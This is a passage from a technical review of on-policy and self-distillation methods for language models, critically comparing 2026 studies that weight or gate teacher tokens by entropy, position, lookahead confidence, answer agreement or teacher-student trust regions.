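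A run with $\gamma = 0$ does isolate the gate's effect, since it gives every token a gate weight of 1 and leaves everything else unchanged. Ke and colleagues report this test only for Qwen3-8B. They compared nine values of $\gamma$ at four points during training. The table shows the average over the six tests, in per cent, for five of those values.

| $\gamma$ | Snapshot 1 | Snapshot 2 | Snapshot 3 | Snapshot 4 | Mean |
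|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no gate) | 67.16 | 67.97 | 67.64 | 66.81 | 67.40 |
| 0.1 | 66.82 | 66.92 | 67.67 | 68.32 | 67.43 |
| 0.3 | 66.99 | 67.47 | 66.53 | 68.23 | 67.31 |
| 0.6 | 66.87 | 67.33 | 67.70 | 68.06 | 67.49 |
| 0.9 | 66.58 | 66.76 | 67.43 | 67.83 | 67.15 |

The gate has a slight advantage when comparing each run's best snapshot, with 68.32% at $\gamma = 0.1$, 68.23% at 0.3 and 67.97% without a gate. It has no advantage in the means, which all lie between 67.15% and 67.49% across the nine runs, with the ungated run in the middle. The ungated run scored higher than all eight gated runs at the second snapshot, but lower than all eight at the fourth (in one case by 0.01 points). A gate might therefore prevent a late decline, but establishing that would take several runs with different random seeds.

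The best snapshot also used the weakest gate, $\gamma = 0.1$, which reduces no token's weight by more than a tenth. A change this mild seems unlikely to add 1.5 points at the last snapshot, and most of that difference is probably variation between runs.

The lookahead variant scored higher on Qwen3-8B, at 69.32%, with $\gamma = 1$ and a window of five tokens. Its lead over the basic gate comes from one 30-problem contest, HMMT 2025, where the score rose from 45.4% to 52.5%. In another comparison at $\gamma = 1$, the HMMT score was 47.5% without lookahead, 37.5% with a window of three tokens, 52.5% with five and 43.3% with seven. A real effect of lookahead would be unlikely to vary so erratically with window size. The variant also beat ungated self-distillation by 1.3 and 1.5 points on two other models, each with 7 billion parameters, again without a $\gamma = 0$ run for comparison.

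Ke and colleagues sorted tokens into ten groups by the teacher's entropy to support the claim that entropy identifies unreliable supervision. The average gap between the teacher's and student's log-probabilities for the written token was 0.002 in the lowest group and 0.329 in the highest, about 140 times as large. But this gap measures disagreement, and either model could be right. Part of the pattern also follows from the measure itself, because when both models are nearly certain of the same token, both log-probabilities are close to zero and can't differ much. A gap of 0.329 means one probability is about 1.39 times the other, and EGRSD already limits that ratio to 1.2 before applying the gate.

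Ke and colleagues acknowledge that entropy is an imperfect proxy for reliability. The second study from May 2026 tested it directly.

### Following the teacher's alternatives

In *When Are Teacher Tokens Reliable?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues followed the teacher's suggestions at uncertain tokens to see where they led. Qwen3-4B first attempted 84 problems from MATH-500 and two years of AIME under the ordinary prompt, and the researchers kept the 62 solutions that reached the right answer. The teacher, which was the same model with the correct final answer in its prompt, then read each solution. The researchers picked up to five positions in each, at least 64 tokens apart, where the teacher's entropy was high and its second choice was a serious alternative to the first.

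At each position they took the teacher's three most likely tokens. For each one, they cut the solution off at that position, added the token, and had the model continue six times under the ordinary prompt. They left the answer out of the prompt because the model could have recovered from almost any token with the answer in view. A position counted as viable if at least two of the three tokens led to the right answer in five or more of their six continuations. It counted as unreliable if each of the three tokens led to the right answer at most twice. They excluded all other positions.

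They found 271 viable positions and 8 unreliable ones. They then tested how well several scores separated the two groups within each problem.

| Score | AUROC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy, averaged over dropout passes | 0.51 | 0.50 to 0.84 |
| Disagreement between dropout passes | 0.51 | 0.50 to 0.62 |
| Precision estimated from dropout passes | 0.54 | 0.50 to 0.69 |
| Entropy over the top 16 tokens | 0.57 | 0.51 to 0.72 |
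| Earliness in the solution | 0.83 | 0.66 to 0.95 |

The measures of uncertainty, including the disagreement score that CaRE-KD uses to skip updates, did little better than guessing when used to identify unreliable positions. Position did much better, because the unreliable positions were concentrated near the start.

With only eight unreliable positions, though, moving one or two of them could change any of these numbers considerably. The interval for average entropy reaches 0.84, so the test can't rule out that entropy works as well as position. All the positions also had high entropy, so the test compares uncertain tokens with very uncertain ones. An entropy score could fail at that and still separate uncertain tokens from confident ones.

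The test also covers only solutions that ended correctly, where the student had not gone irreparably wrong. Its teacher saw only the final answer, while the teacher in self-distillation normally sees a full solution. Seeing the answer alone changes the model's predictions very little. Averaged over ten models, Yang Li and colleagues found that teacher and student had the same top choice at 98.0% of positions when the teacher saw only the answer, and at 93.3% when it saw the solution. The test may therefore measure the model's own uncertainty more than a well-informed teacher's.

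The effect of position also has a simpler explanation. A continuation from an early token has nearly the whole problem left to solve, far more than one from a late token. Suppose the model solves a problem in 30% of attempts and the teacher's early suggestions make no difference. Each of the three tokens then has a 74% chance of succeeding at most twice in six tries, and the chance that all three do so is 41%. The position would often count as unreliable even though nothing was wrong with the teacher's choices. Comparing scores within each problem doesn't remove this effect, because the amount of work left changes within the problem. Measuring how often continuations from the student's own token at the same position fail would show how much of the failure rate comes from the teacher's suggestions.

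### Weighting by position

Liu and colleagues turned the finding into a training rule, PW-OPSD, which ignores entropy and gives early tokens less weight. If $r$ is a token's position as a fraction of the attempt's length, its weight is

$$w = 0.25 + 0.75\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{r - 0.3}{0.1}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ again rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The weight is about 0.29 at the start, 0.63 three-tenths of the way through and 0.96 at six-tenths. PW-OPSD also averages the loss within each attempt before averaging across attempts, so that long attempts don't count for more.

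The rule doesn't quite match the test it is based on. The test measured position within complete solutions, which could run to many thousands of tokens, but training attempts stop at 1,024 tokens. In an attempt that would have continued to 10,000 tokens, the 900th token is early, but PW-OPSD treats it as late and gives it almost full weight.

Compared with ungated self-distillation, PW-OPSD raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 75.2% to 76.2% on AIME 2024 and from 66.7% to 67.8% on AIME 2025. It made no difference on MATH-500 and lowered the HMMT score from 43.9% to 43.3%. The average gain over the four tests was 0.39 points, and two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters gained 0.50 and 0.35.

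The AIME 2024 gain appeared only when position weighting was combined with the new averaging. The weights alone gave 74.5% and the averaging alone gave 74.7%, both below the 75.2% of the unmodified method. Each change may depend on the other, since a relative position means most when every attempt counts equally. But the standard deviations across repeated evaluations ranged from 0.4 to 1.0 points, so chance could account for much of the pattern. Yang Li and colleagues also got better results from training on only the first 256 tokens than on only the last 256, which conflicts with giving early tokens less weight.

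In the same experiments, EOPD, which adds forward KL where the teacher is uncertain, scored 1.6 and 1.0 points lower than ungated self-distillation on the two AIME tests. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the entropy rule, because EOPD also uses reverse KL on all tokens, while self-distillation uses forward KL. Zhao and colleagues had already found forward KL much better for this kind of training. After 50 steps, forward KL raised Qwen3-1.7B's score on AIME 2025 from 36.7% to 43.9%, compared with 37.5% for reverse KL.

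### Ambiguity and unreliability

The branch test can separate two properties that an entropy gate combines. A teacher is ambiguous at a token if it spreads its probability over several continuations. It is unreliable there if its most probable continuations lead the student away from a right answer. A teacher that gives equal probability to factoring a quadratic and completing the square is ambiguous but reliable. The teacher that gave the wrong sum, 12, a probability of 0.97 was unreliable without being ambiguous.

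For this model and these problems, the test is good evidence against the assumption that high entropy means the teacher is wrong. Of the 279 uncertain positions with a clear label, 97% were viable. The test used at most five positions from each of 62 solutions, so at most 31 were unclear. Even if all of those were unreliable, nearly nine in ten uncertain positions would still be viable. This finding doesn't depend on the noisy AUROC figures. It also doesn't contradict the better scores that Farquhar and colleagues found for entropy over whole answers to factual questions, which usually have only one right answer.

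If most uncertain tokens are harmless, removing them should sometimes deprive the student of useful training. Yang Li and colleagues tested this by masking tokens according to the student's entropy. EGRSD's gate uses a different quantity, but the student and teacher start out as the same model and differ only in their prompts. The table gives average accuracy (%) on four competition tests for attempts of 256 tokens.

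| Tokens in the loss | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | OLMo-3-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 34.0 | 75.4 | 39.5 |
| All | 38.1 | 70.3 | 42.9 |
| All but the most uncertain 20% | 33.2 | 74.5 | 44.1 |
| Only the most uncertain 20% | 36.9 | 71.8 | 42.2 |

Masking the most uncertain fifth of tokens eliminated the smallest student's gain and slightly increased OLMo's. Training without the mask lowered Qwen3-4B-Thinking's score from 75.4% to 70.3%, and with the mask, only to 74.5%. These are single training runs, but the smallest student's result is the most relevant one here.

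*Condition-Contrastive Extrapolation for On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) reports gains from the opposite gate, which adds an extra loss only where the teacher is uncertain. This beat adding the loss at every token on all six tests, by 0.30 to 2.48 points. But adding it at every token also increased the total loss, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of where the loss is applied from the effect of its size.

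A gate that gives uncertain tokens less weight could help for a reason other than teacher error. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (Kaur, Ri and colleagues, 2026) found that feedback from a teacher that knows the answer can suppress branching and damage the search that long reasoning depends on. Reducing the weight at branching points might protect that search even where all the teacher's suggestions are sound.

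How much the gate matters also depends on whether the teacher's signal carries useful information. Nguyen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Likelihood Is Not Automatically Value*, scored attempts at AIME 2025 problems by gpt-oss-20b. The score compared each token's probability after the model had read a helpful explanation with its probability after a misleading one. Averaged over an attempt, it barely separated right attempts from wrong ones (AUROC 0.505). Training with such scores gave 24% to 34% accuracy, compared with 64.2% for training on the correctness of final answers alone. In a related experiment on biology questions with Qwen3-8B, the AUROC was between 0.81 and 0.92, and training raised accuracy by about 27 points.

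In the mathematics experiment, the 10% of tokens with the highest entropy carried 57% to 71% of the total token-level signal. An entropy gate would therefore change the training considerably, but Xuan-Phi Nguyen and colleagues didn't test one. If the signal is no better than chance at telling right attempts from wrong ones, weakening it may help simply by moving the training closer to using the answer reward alone.

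None of these experiments measures confident errors, and the branch test excluded them because it covered only positions where the teacher was unsure. A teacher that has been given the answer may confidently favour stating the result before the student's text has justified it, much like the rationales that Jungseob Lee and colleagues found harmful. An entropy gate would miss this error, but researchers could adapt the branch test to find it. They would choose positions where the teacher is confident of a token the student didn't write, then continue from that token without the answer.

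Self-distillation may be a poor setting for studying confident errors. Yang Li and colleagues gave the teacher only a final answer, which they sometimes made false. Qwen3-1.7B rose from 34.0% to 39.9% with correct answers, to 42.2% when they replaced every answer $n$ with $10n + 1$, and to 40.8% when the replacement rule varied. The model might have recovered the true answer from the fixed rule, and training attempts of 1,024 tokens may often have ended before the answer mattered. Still, if a false answer in the teacher's prompt does no measurable harm, a gate can do little to help. That may not hold for a small student that learns new facts or calculations from a larger model.

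## When the student's errors make the teacher unreliable

In self-distillation, the teacher scores text it could have written itself, but a separate, larger teacher has to score text from a weaker model. The larger teacher's guidance gets worse as that text gets longer. Yanjiang Liu and colleagues measured this decline in *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* (May 2026) and called it supervision fidelity decay. Their students had 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, so the findings apply directly to small students.

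### Handing the problem over

In the main test, the 1.5-billion-parameter student began solving AIME problems. The researchers cut its text off at different lengths and had a 32-billion-parameter teacher finish each solution. The longer the student's text, the fewer problems the teacher solved, and the lower the average probability of the teacher's most likely next token. That probability stayed much higher when the teacher continued its own text, so length alone doesn't explain the drop.

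They fitted a falling S-shaped curve to the teacher's accuracy:

$$\text{accuracy}(t) = b + \frac{A}{1 + e^{\varepsilon(t - t^*)}}$$

Here $t$ is the length of the student's text in thousands of tokens, $b$ is the level at which the teacher's accuracy settles, $A$ is the size of the drop, $\varepsilon$ is its steepness and $t^*$ is its midpoint. For the original student, accuracy settles at 0.41 and the midpoint is 7,430 tokens. After on-policy distillation, accuracy settles at 0.23 and the midpoint is 7,040 tokens. The table gives the teacher's accuracy from the two fitted curves.

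| Student text before the handover | Original student | Student after distillation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 70% |
| 2,000 tokens | 67% | 66% |
| 7,000 tokens | 59% | 50% |
| 14,000 tokens | 48% | 31% |

Distillation improved the student's scores but made its long texts harder for the teacher to continue. Some of this may be because the long texts left after distillation come from harder problems. A solution tends to reach 14,000 tokens when the problem is hard, and a better student finishes the easy problems sooner.

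*Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) avoids that problem by using only solutions longer than 16,000 tokens and cutting each at several points. The teacher's advantage over the student still fell, from 37 percentage points after 1,000 tokens to 2 after 16,000. The decline can start much earlier. In *Less is More* (2026), a 1.7-billion-parameter teacher was no better than its 1.5-billion-parameter student after about 300 tokens of the student's text.

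The student's text may still be repairable even when the teacher fails to correct it. In *Meet Students Where They Are* (2026), a Qwen3-4B teacher was 48.5 points more accurate than its student when both started from the problem alone, but only 9.9 points more accurate when it took over after 90% of the student's response. Adapting the teacher to student text raised this second lead to 35.2 points, recovering most of the lost advantage. The original teacher therefore failed mainly because it was not adapted to continuing this kind of text.

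### Why a flat teacher cannot correct the student

As the teacher becomes less confident, its probabilities spread out. On-policy distillation usually trains with reverse KL, which changes token $i$'s logit in proportion to $q_i\,[\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) - \log(q_i/p_i)]$, where $q$ is the student's distribution and $p$ is the teacher's. If the teacher gives every token the same probability, $p_i$ cancels out and leaves $-q_i\,[\log q_i + H(q)]$, which depends only on the student's own probabilities.

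The table shows this for the earlier sum, whose correct answer is 14. The student assigns a probability of 0.70 to its top answer, which is either 12 or 14, 0.20 to the other of those two, and 0.10 to 15. The confident teacher assigns 0.90 to 14 and 0.05 each to 12 and 15. The flat teacher assigns one-third to each answer.

| Student's favourite | Teacher | Push on 12 | Push on 14 | Push on 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
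| 12 (wrong) | Confident | −0.72 | +0.62 | +0.09 |
| 12 (wrong) | Flat | −0.31 | +0.16 | +0.15 |
| 14 (right) | Confident | −0.24 | +0.30 | −0.05 |
| 14 (right) | Flat | +0.16 | −0.31 | +0.15 |

The confident teacher raises the student's probability of answering 14 in both cases. The flat teacher lowers the probability of whichever answer the student prefers, right or wrong, and raises the other two almost equally. The flat teacher's update is still fairly large but carries no information about the sum.

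Yanjiang Liu and colleagues say instead that a flat teacher reinforces the student's existing preferences and sharpens its predictions, but their own formula implies the flattening in the table. They also give an upper limit on how much the teacher's log-probabilities can vary across the student's tokens, but the proof assumes that no token has a probability below $1/|V|$, which is false for any confident teacher. Their main point holds despite both mistakes, because the variation does vanish when the teacher is completely flat. Real teachers rarely are, so the correction usually weakens without disappearing.

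When the student writes a token that the teacher would not have chosen, the text becomes less familiar to the teacher, so its next prediction is flatter and corrects the student less. The student therefore keeps writing such tokens, and the teacher has to score more unfamiliar text in the next round of training. The published argument for this loop assumes that unfamiliar text weakens the teacher's signal, so the evidence for the loop has to come from experiments.

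Several findings fit the idea that the student's errors make the teacher unreliable. *ADWIN* (2026) found that the teacher's predictions became broader at later positions in a response, while fewer of the student's responses had stayed among the teacher's top choices up to that point. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, a student trained on responses of up to 15,000 tokens became unstable first at the end of its responses, and the instability spread towards the beginning as training continued. Limits of 3,000 and 7,000 tokens gave the best results. *Less is More* trained on only the first 50 to 200 tokens, which beat training on full responses.

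### Rewarding tokens that keep the teacher confident

Cutting responses short avoids the unreliable region but gives the student no help there. Yanjiang Liu and colleagues instead try to steer the student towards text that the teacher can still follow. They had noticed that the teacher's confidence jumped when it took over from the student, though the jump was smaller after 14,000 tokens than after 2,000. Even when the teacher has no clear preference among the next tokens, it may be much more confident after one of them than after another.

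Their method, Lookahead Group Reward (LGR), takes the student's eight most likely tokens at a position and appends each one to the text in turn. For each candidate $v$, it records the teacher's highest probability at the following position:

$$c(v) = \max_k\, p(k \mid x, y_{<t}, v)$$

It then subtracts the average of the eight values and divides by their standard deviation. The result, $R(v)$, joins the usual comparison between teacher and student, so that the total reward for a token is

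$$\log p(v) - \log q(v) + \gamma R(v)$$

with $\gamma = 1$ in the main runs. (The paper's printed loss adds $R$ to a quantity that training minimises, which would penalise confidence, so the sign there must be a slip.)

Suppose the teacher's confidence after three candidates is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, respectively. Their rewards are +1.22, 0 and −1.22. If the confidences were 0.32, 0.30 and 0.28, the rewards would be the same. This scaling lets the method compare candidates even when the teacher's confidence is low after all of them, but it also turns tiny differences, which may be noise, into full-sized rewards.

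LGR applies this reward only where the student's own entropy is above 0.2, which is about 10% of positions once training stabilizes. An ordinary gate on the teacher's entropy would have turned off the reward where the teacher was weakest. To save time, the teacher scores the candidates as branches of one text instead of reprocessing the whole text for each.

The 7-billion-parameter student, which learned from the 32-billion-parameter teacher, averaged 48.35% with LGR across five mathematics contests and a programming test. This was 2.57 points higher than the 45.78% it averaged with ordinary on-policy distillation. The 1.5-billion-parameter student, which had different teachers, gained 1.61 points. A public version of the 7-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning averaged 50.22%, but its training data and budget were different.

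If LGR works by slowing the decay, it should help most with long responses. The next table shows the 1.5-billion-parameter student's average score over AIME 2024, 2025 and 2026 for different limits on response length during training.

| Longest response in training | Ordinary distillation | LGR | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 tokens | 36.4 | 33.9 | −2.5 |
| 9,000 tokens | 37.2 | 38.8 | +1.5 |
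| 16,000 tokens | 37.4 | 38.6 | +1.3 |
| 39,000 tokens | 35.1 | 39.3 | +4.2 |

The pattern matches the prediction. The gain is larger at 39,000 tokens mostly because ordinary distillation gets worse, while LGR stays about level. On AIME 2026 alone, the gain at that length was 4.92 points (from 30.00% to 34.92%), or about one and a half of the contest's 30 problems, but at 3,000 tokens LGR lost 5.42 points. Results from single contests are too noisy to support the claim, so the averages are better evidence.

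Two further tests show the limits of confidence as a reward. With $\gamma = 10$, the student wrote repetitive text and its AIME average fell to 31.8%. Repetitive text is easy to predict, so the teacher stays confident. When the researchers replaced the teacher's top probability with its entropy, the average was 32.5%, lower than with no lookahead reward. They had argued that the two measures would rank the candidates the same way. Either the rankings differ more than they expected, or training runs vary by several points.

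The reward also doesn't measure whether the candidate itself is right. The teacher may be equally confident that a full stop comes next after "12" and after "14". It may be less confident about what follows "Wait", because many thoughts could come next. LGR could therefore discourage the words of doubt whose loss Kim and colleagues linked to worse reasoning, although the LGR experiments didn't count those words.

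### Confidence and the ability to finish

This case is more encouraging for entropy gates than the previous ones. The teacher's confidence fell along with its ability to finish the problem, so low confidence was a sign that its guidance had become less useful. The teacher may be uncertain about one token because several continuations are good, but that is unlikely to explain low confidence over a long stretch of text.

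The handover test alone can't establish the link, because any two quantities that both fall with length will appear related. *Learning Dynamics of On-Policy Distillation* (Hong, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) adds evidence from one position at different stages of training. The student was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had never learned to write long solutions, and the teacher was a reasoning model of the same size.

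Early in training, the teacher discouraged the student from answering too soon. The student's responses became longer and then incoherent. Between training batches 20 and 35, the average probability of the teacher's top choice fell from 0.51 to 0.29 at tokens 1,536 to 2,047, but only from 0.81 to 0.78 in the first 512 tokens. By batch 200, it had fallen to 0.17 in the later range and 0.40 in the first 512 tokens, so the teacher had become uncertain even near the start of responses.

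Hong and colleagues tested whether the text itself had become harder to continue by having the original student finish responses whose openings came from three stages of training. The original student solved 48.4% of the problems when it wrote the whole response. The table shows the change from that rate for each stage, alongside the teacher's confidence at about the same stage.

| Training step | Teacher's top probability, first 512 tokens | Change in success after 256 tokens | Teacher's top probability, tokens 1,536–2,047 | Change in success after 1,024 tokens |
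|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.77 | +2.1 | 0.27 | −8.1 |
| 100 | 0.80 | −1.7 | 0.43 | −7.6 |
| 200 | 0.40 | −5.9 | 0.17 | −8.5 |

The original student could finish the text about as well as its own where the teacher was confident, but had more difficulty where the teacher was unsure. This comparison is approximate because the confidence figures come from training problems and slightly different positions, and all the results come from one training run. But difficulty and confidence were measured with different models, so they wouldn't agree automatically.

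Accuracy on mathematics problems declined during training, but the training loss did not reflect this. The loss rose from 0.58 to 0.85 over the first 20 updates, then fell to 0.07 as the student learned to match the teacher's predictions, which contained little guidance.

The teacher's high confidence is less informative than its low confidence. At batch 10, its top probability at tokens 1,536 to 2,047 was 0.94, higher than anywhere near the start of the response. Few responses can have been that long so early in training, and the ones that were may have been repetitive, as responses were when LGR's reward was too strong.

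Training the student on the teacher's own solutions before on-policy distillation may prevent much of the drift. When Hong and colleagues increased the number of passes through these solutions from one to four, the student's MATH-500 score before on-policy distillation hardly changed (it stayed between 45.7% and 47.1%), but its score afterwards rose from 45.9% to 56.2%. The teacher was also generally less uncertain about text from a student prepared this way.

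### Early or late

All this suggests trusting the teacher less towards the end of a response. PW-OPSD, however, gives less weight to the beginning, because the teacher's suggestions failed more often at early positions in the branch test behind the method. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different teachers, different solutions and different meanings of "reliable".

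LGR's teacher is a separate model that is good at solving problems. Its advantage over the student depends on interpreting the text so far, and it loses that advantage when the text is unfamiliar. In the branch test, the teacher and student were the same model, so the student's style was always familiar to the teacher. Yanjiang Liu and colleagues found that teacher and student agreed much more closely when the teacher was a further-trained version of the student's base model than when the two came from different base models.

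An informed teacher also has a different kind of information. *Train Ahead, Distill Back* (2026) found that a teacher shown only the final answer, as in the branch test, differs from the student mostly on the tokens that state the answer and very little on the reasoning, so its main advantage comes near the end. *Self-Distilled RLVR* (2026) reports that a student can't properly match predictions that depend on information it never sees.

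The two kinds of teacher also differ in how well their scores reflect correctness. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, two external teachers' average scores separated right responses from wrong ones with AUROCs of 0.73 and 0.75. Xuan-Phi Nguyen and colleagues cite a study of informed teachers in which right and wrong responses had indistinguishable loss per token. The external teacher with the AUROC of 0.75 still failed to improve its student, so scores that reflect correctness aren't enough for learning.

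Informed teachers may have trouble with student text too. *Adaptive Supervised Anchoring for On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that two such teachers predicted 78.0% and 80.4% of the reference tokens when they read the reference text, but only 3.0% and 6.5% when they read the student's. This comparison exaggerates the decline because it counts a prediction as correct only if it matches the reference token at the same position. If the student adds one word at the start, the teacher looks wrong everywhere after it.

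The choice of solutions may matter even more than the choice of teacher. The handover test used the student's text whether or not it was heading for the right answer, while the branch test kept only solutions that ended correctly. This difference alone can reverse the trend, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose a solution takes 14,000 tokens and the student has a 5% chance of making an irreparable mistake in every 1,000 tokens. If the text is still sound, whichever model takes over has a 98% chance of getting through each remaining 1,000 tokens.

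| Student text so far | Success from all solutions | Success from solutions that end correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 75% |
| 7,000 tokens | 61% | 87% |
| 14,000 tokens | 49% | 100% |

Across all solutions, later text is worse because it more often contains a fatal mistake. Correct solutions contain no fatal mistakes, so their later text is better because less work remains. Whoever takes over is equally skilled in both columns.

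The tests also defined reliability differently. In the handover test, a teacher was reliable if it could finish the problem itself. In the branch test, it was reliable if the student could still finish after accepting one of its suggested tokens. Late in a correct solution, almost any sensible token passes the branch test, including ones that teach the student nothing. Early tokens can determine the whole approach, so they fail more often and may also be more useful in training. That would fit the better results Yang Li and colleagues got from early tokens, even with an informed teacher.

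In practice, the two methods barely overlap, because PW-OPSD's short training attempts end long before the 32-billion-parameter teacher's accuracy has done most of its declining. The exact weighting also matters little. *When Are Teacher Tokens Reliable?* tried four schedules, from mild to aggressive, and all four raised the average score on four tests by 0.30 to 0.65 points.

These differences could explain the whole conflict, but no experiment has changed them one at a time. Researchers could do so by giving an external teacher and an informed teacher the same student texts, right and wrong, and measuring reliability in both senses at the same positions. Until then, the handover results are the better guide for a small student with a separate, larger teacher, because they come from that setting. They support reducing the teacher's weight late in long responses, but the teacher's reliability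 can start to decline after a few hundred tokens or several thousand, so the starting point has to be measured for each pair of models.

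## Gating by agreement or by checked answers

The gates described so far evaluate a teacher using the probabilities it produces as it processes a text. A developer can instead have the teacher solve the same problem several times and use a program to check whether the answers agree or, if there is an answer key, whether they are correct.

### Agreement among a teacher's answers

In *GATES*, Stein, Huang and Goldstein (2026) gated by agreement because their training questions had no answer key. Teacher and student were the same model, Qwen3-4B-Base, with different prompts. The teacher's prompt contained a mathematical document and a question that another model had written from it, while the student's contained only the question. The teacher answered each question eight times. If at least four answers agreed, the student trained on the solutions that reached the most common answer. Otherwise,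 it skipped the question.

The next table gives accuracy in per cent. The score on public tests is for a majority vote over eight answers.

| Training | 50 held-out questions | Four public mathematics tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.0 | 20.2 |
| All tutor solutions | 54.0 | 32.3 |
| GATES without the gate | 54.0 | 31.1 |
| GATES | 62.0 | 35.4 |

Most of the rise on the public tests, and half of the rise on the held-out questions, came without the gate. The gate added 4.3 points on the public tests and 8 points on the held-out questions, which is four questions out of 50. The reference answers for those 50 questions were themselves majority answers from a 32-billion-parameter model, so a mistake that both models made would count as correct. When the models gave a single greedy answer to each public question, GATES scored 40.0% and training on all tutor solutions scored 40.3%. The gate seems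 to have made the student's repeated answers more consistent without making its best answer more accurate. (Both models scored higher with one answer than with a vote, which is unusual, and the paper doesn't explain it.)

The experiment may also understate the value of agreement. Before training, Stein and colleagues dropped every question on which fewer than five of eight tutor answers agreed, so even the "ungated" students trained on filtered questions. If the most common answer comes up 70% of the time, a fresh set of eight attempts has a 94% chance of passing the four-vote gate. During training, the gate therefore probably mainly discarded minority solutions and seldom skipped a whole question.

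Stein and colleagues think the gate also removed solutions that made sense only with the document in view. Without the gate, the model answered 72% of the held-out questions correctly as tutor but 54% as student. With the gate, the gap shrank from 18 points to 6.

### When the answers share a mistake

Agreement works as a filter because independent mistakes rarely coincide. Suppose a teacher gives the right answer to a question 30% of the time and each of seven wrong answers 10% of the time. In eight attempts, the right answer has a 19% chance of appearing at least four times, while the chance that some wrong answer does so is about 4%. A gate that requires four matching answers would skip most questions of this kind, but about 85% of the answers it accepted would be right, compared with 30% of single attempts.

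Suppose the teacher gives one particular wrong answer 80% of the time. That answer gets at least four votes in 99% of cases, and the student trains on the solutions that led to it. More attempts, with the threshold still at half, would bring that figure closer to 100%. The self-consistent errors that Tan and colleagues counted, in which all sixteen answers meant the same thing, would pass any gate of this kind.

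Gkountouras, Jukić and Titov (2026), in *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation*, found both effects in training. Their method, CANON, samples 32 solutions to a problem and gives a frozen copy of the model one that reached the most common answer. The frozen copy then scores all of the student's attempts. Training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model this way on 83 competition problems raised its accuracy on those same problems from 66.0% to 76.5%. Using verified solutions instead raised it only slightly more, to 76.9%, but on graduate-level science questions the verified version led by eight points. Students improved most on problems where the most common answer was correct but few samples reached it, and got worse on problems where a large majority of samples agreed on a wrong answer.

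How well agreement predicts errors depends on the task. Phillips, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty*, drew 32 answers per question from seven models of 3 to 8 billion parameters and computed semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning. Its average AUROC for finding wrong answers was 0.804 on trivia questions but 0.663 on open-ended questions from MMLU, which more often require reasoning. A simpler measure, the spread of the answers' meanings as vectors, scored 0.699 and 0.647. The spread is zero whenever a model repeats the same answer, even a wrong one, so Phillips and colleagues trained a small network to predict the spread from the model's internal state before it answers. Repeated answers could then still get different scores, but the network's AUROC was about the same as the spread's (0.708 and 0.623).

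A model can also grade its own attempts. Pan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Generated Responses*, asked a frozen copy of the student to rate each attempt from 1 to 5. They then weighted the attempt's distillation loss by

$$w = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\bar{s}\,c + \tfrac{1}{2}\,u$$

where $\bar{s}$ is the rating rescaled to run from 0 to 1, $c$ is the judge's confidence in that rating (one minus its normalised entropy), and $u$ is the student's average normalised entropy over the attempt. The teacher was the current model with its own complete attempt in the prompt. Over eleven reasoning tests, Qwen3-4B rose from 61.56% to 70.47%.

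The judge's contribution to that gain appears small. Weighting by $u$ alone, which ignores quality, gave 69.93%, and weighting by $\bar{s}c$ alone gave 70.12%. Pan and colleagues did not train with equal weights, so the benefit of any weighting is unknown. Ratings alone could hardly act as a gate, because the judge gave at least 99.2% of completed attempts a 4 or a 5 in the three summaries Pan and colleagues report. The judge's confidence did track GPT-5.6 Sol's assessments of quality on 200 attempts. But after step 150, the student's accuracy fell while the judge's confidence kept rising and the student's entropy kept falling. Pan and colleagues warn that the judge can confidently endorse wrong answers because it shares its errors with the model it grades.

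### Agreement between teacher and student

*Trust Region On-Policy Distillation* (Xing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gates individual tokens by how closely the teacher and student agree. The students had 1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters and learned from separate teachers with 4 and 7 billion, so the results apply directly to small students.

Their method, TrOPD, addresses a weakness of on-policy distillation on long texts. To save memory, training often compares teacher and student only on the token the student wrote, using $\log p(y_t) - \log q(y_t)$. If the student gave that token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher 0.6, the difference is 0.18. If the teacher gave it one in a million, the difference is −13.1, and that one token outweighs about seventy ordinary ones. TrOPD therefore trusts each token with probability

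$$\min\left(1, \frac{p(y_t)}{q(y_t)}\right)$$

and applies the usual loss only to trusted tokens. For the others, it uses forward KL over the teacher's 64 most likely tokens. Early in training, the student also continues from openings that the teacher wrote.

The table compares average percentage scores on tests of mathematics, science and programming. The tests for the 1.7-billion-parameter student also cover following instructions.

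| Training | 1.5B student | 1.7B student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7 | 39.9 |
| Ordinary on-policy distillation | 37.1 | 48.3 |
| Only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy | 36.9 | 48.1 |
| EOPD | 38.0 | 48.9 |
| TrOPD | 40.6 | 51.7 |

Both entropy rules gained less than a point or lost slightly. One keeps only high-entropy tokens, and the other, EOPD, adds forward KL where the teacher is uncertain. Neither reduces an uncertain teacher's influence, so the table includes no test of a gate like GateKD's.

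TrOPD gains more from adding teacher signal than from removing it. On three mathematics tests, the 1.5-billion-parameter student scored 46.8% with ordinary distillation. Masking the extreme tokens gave 47.7%, training on them with forward KL gave 49.0%, and adding the teacher's openings gave 49.9%.

TrOPD doesn't protect the student from a confident error either. It stabilises training when the two models differ, regardless of which is right. In the earlier sum, the wrong teacher gave 12 a probability of 0.97 and the right answer, 14, a probability of 0.02, while the student gave each option one-third. If the student writes 12, TrOPD always treats the token as trusted, and the loss makes the student more likely to write it again. If the student writes 14, TrOPD treats the token as trusted only 6% of the time, and otherwise forward KL pulls the student towards 12.

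### Checking the teacher before training

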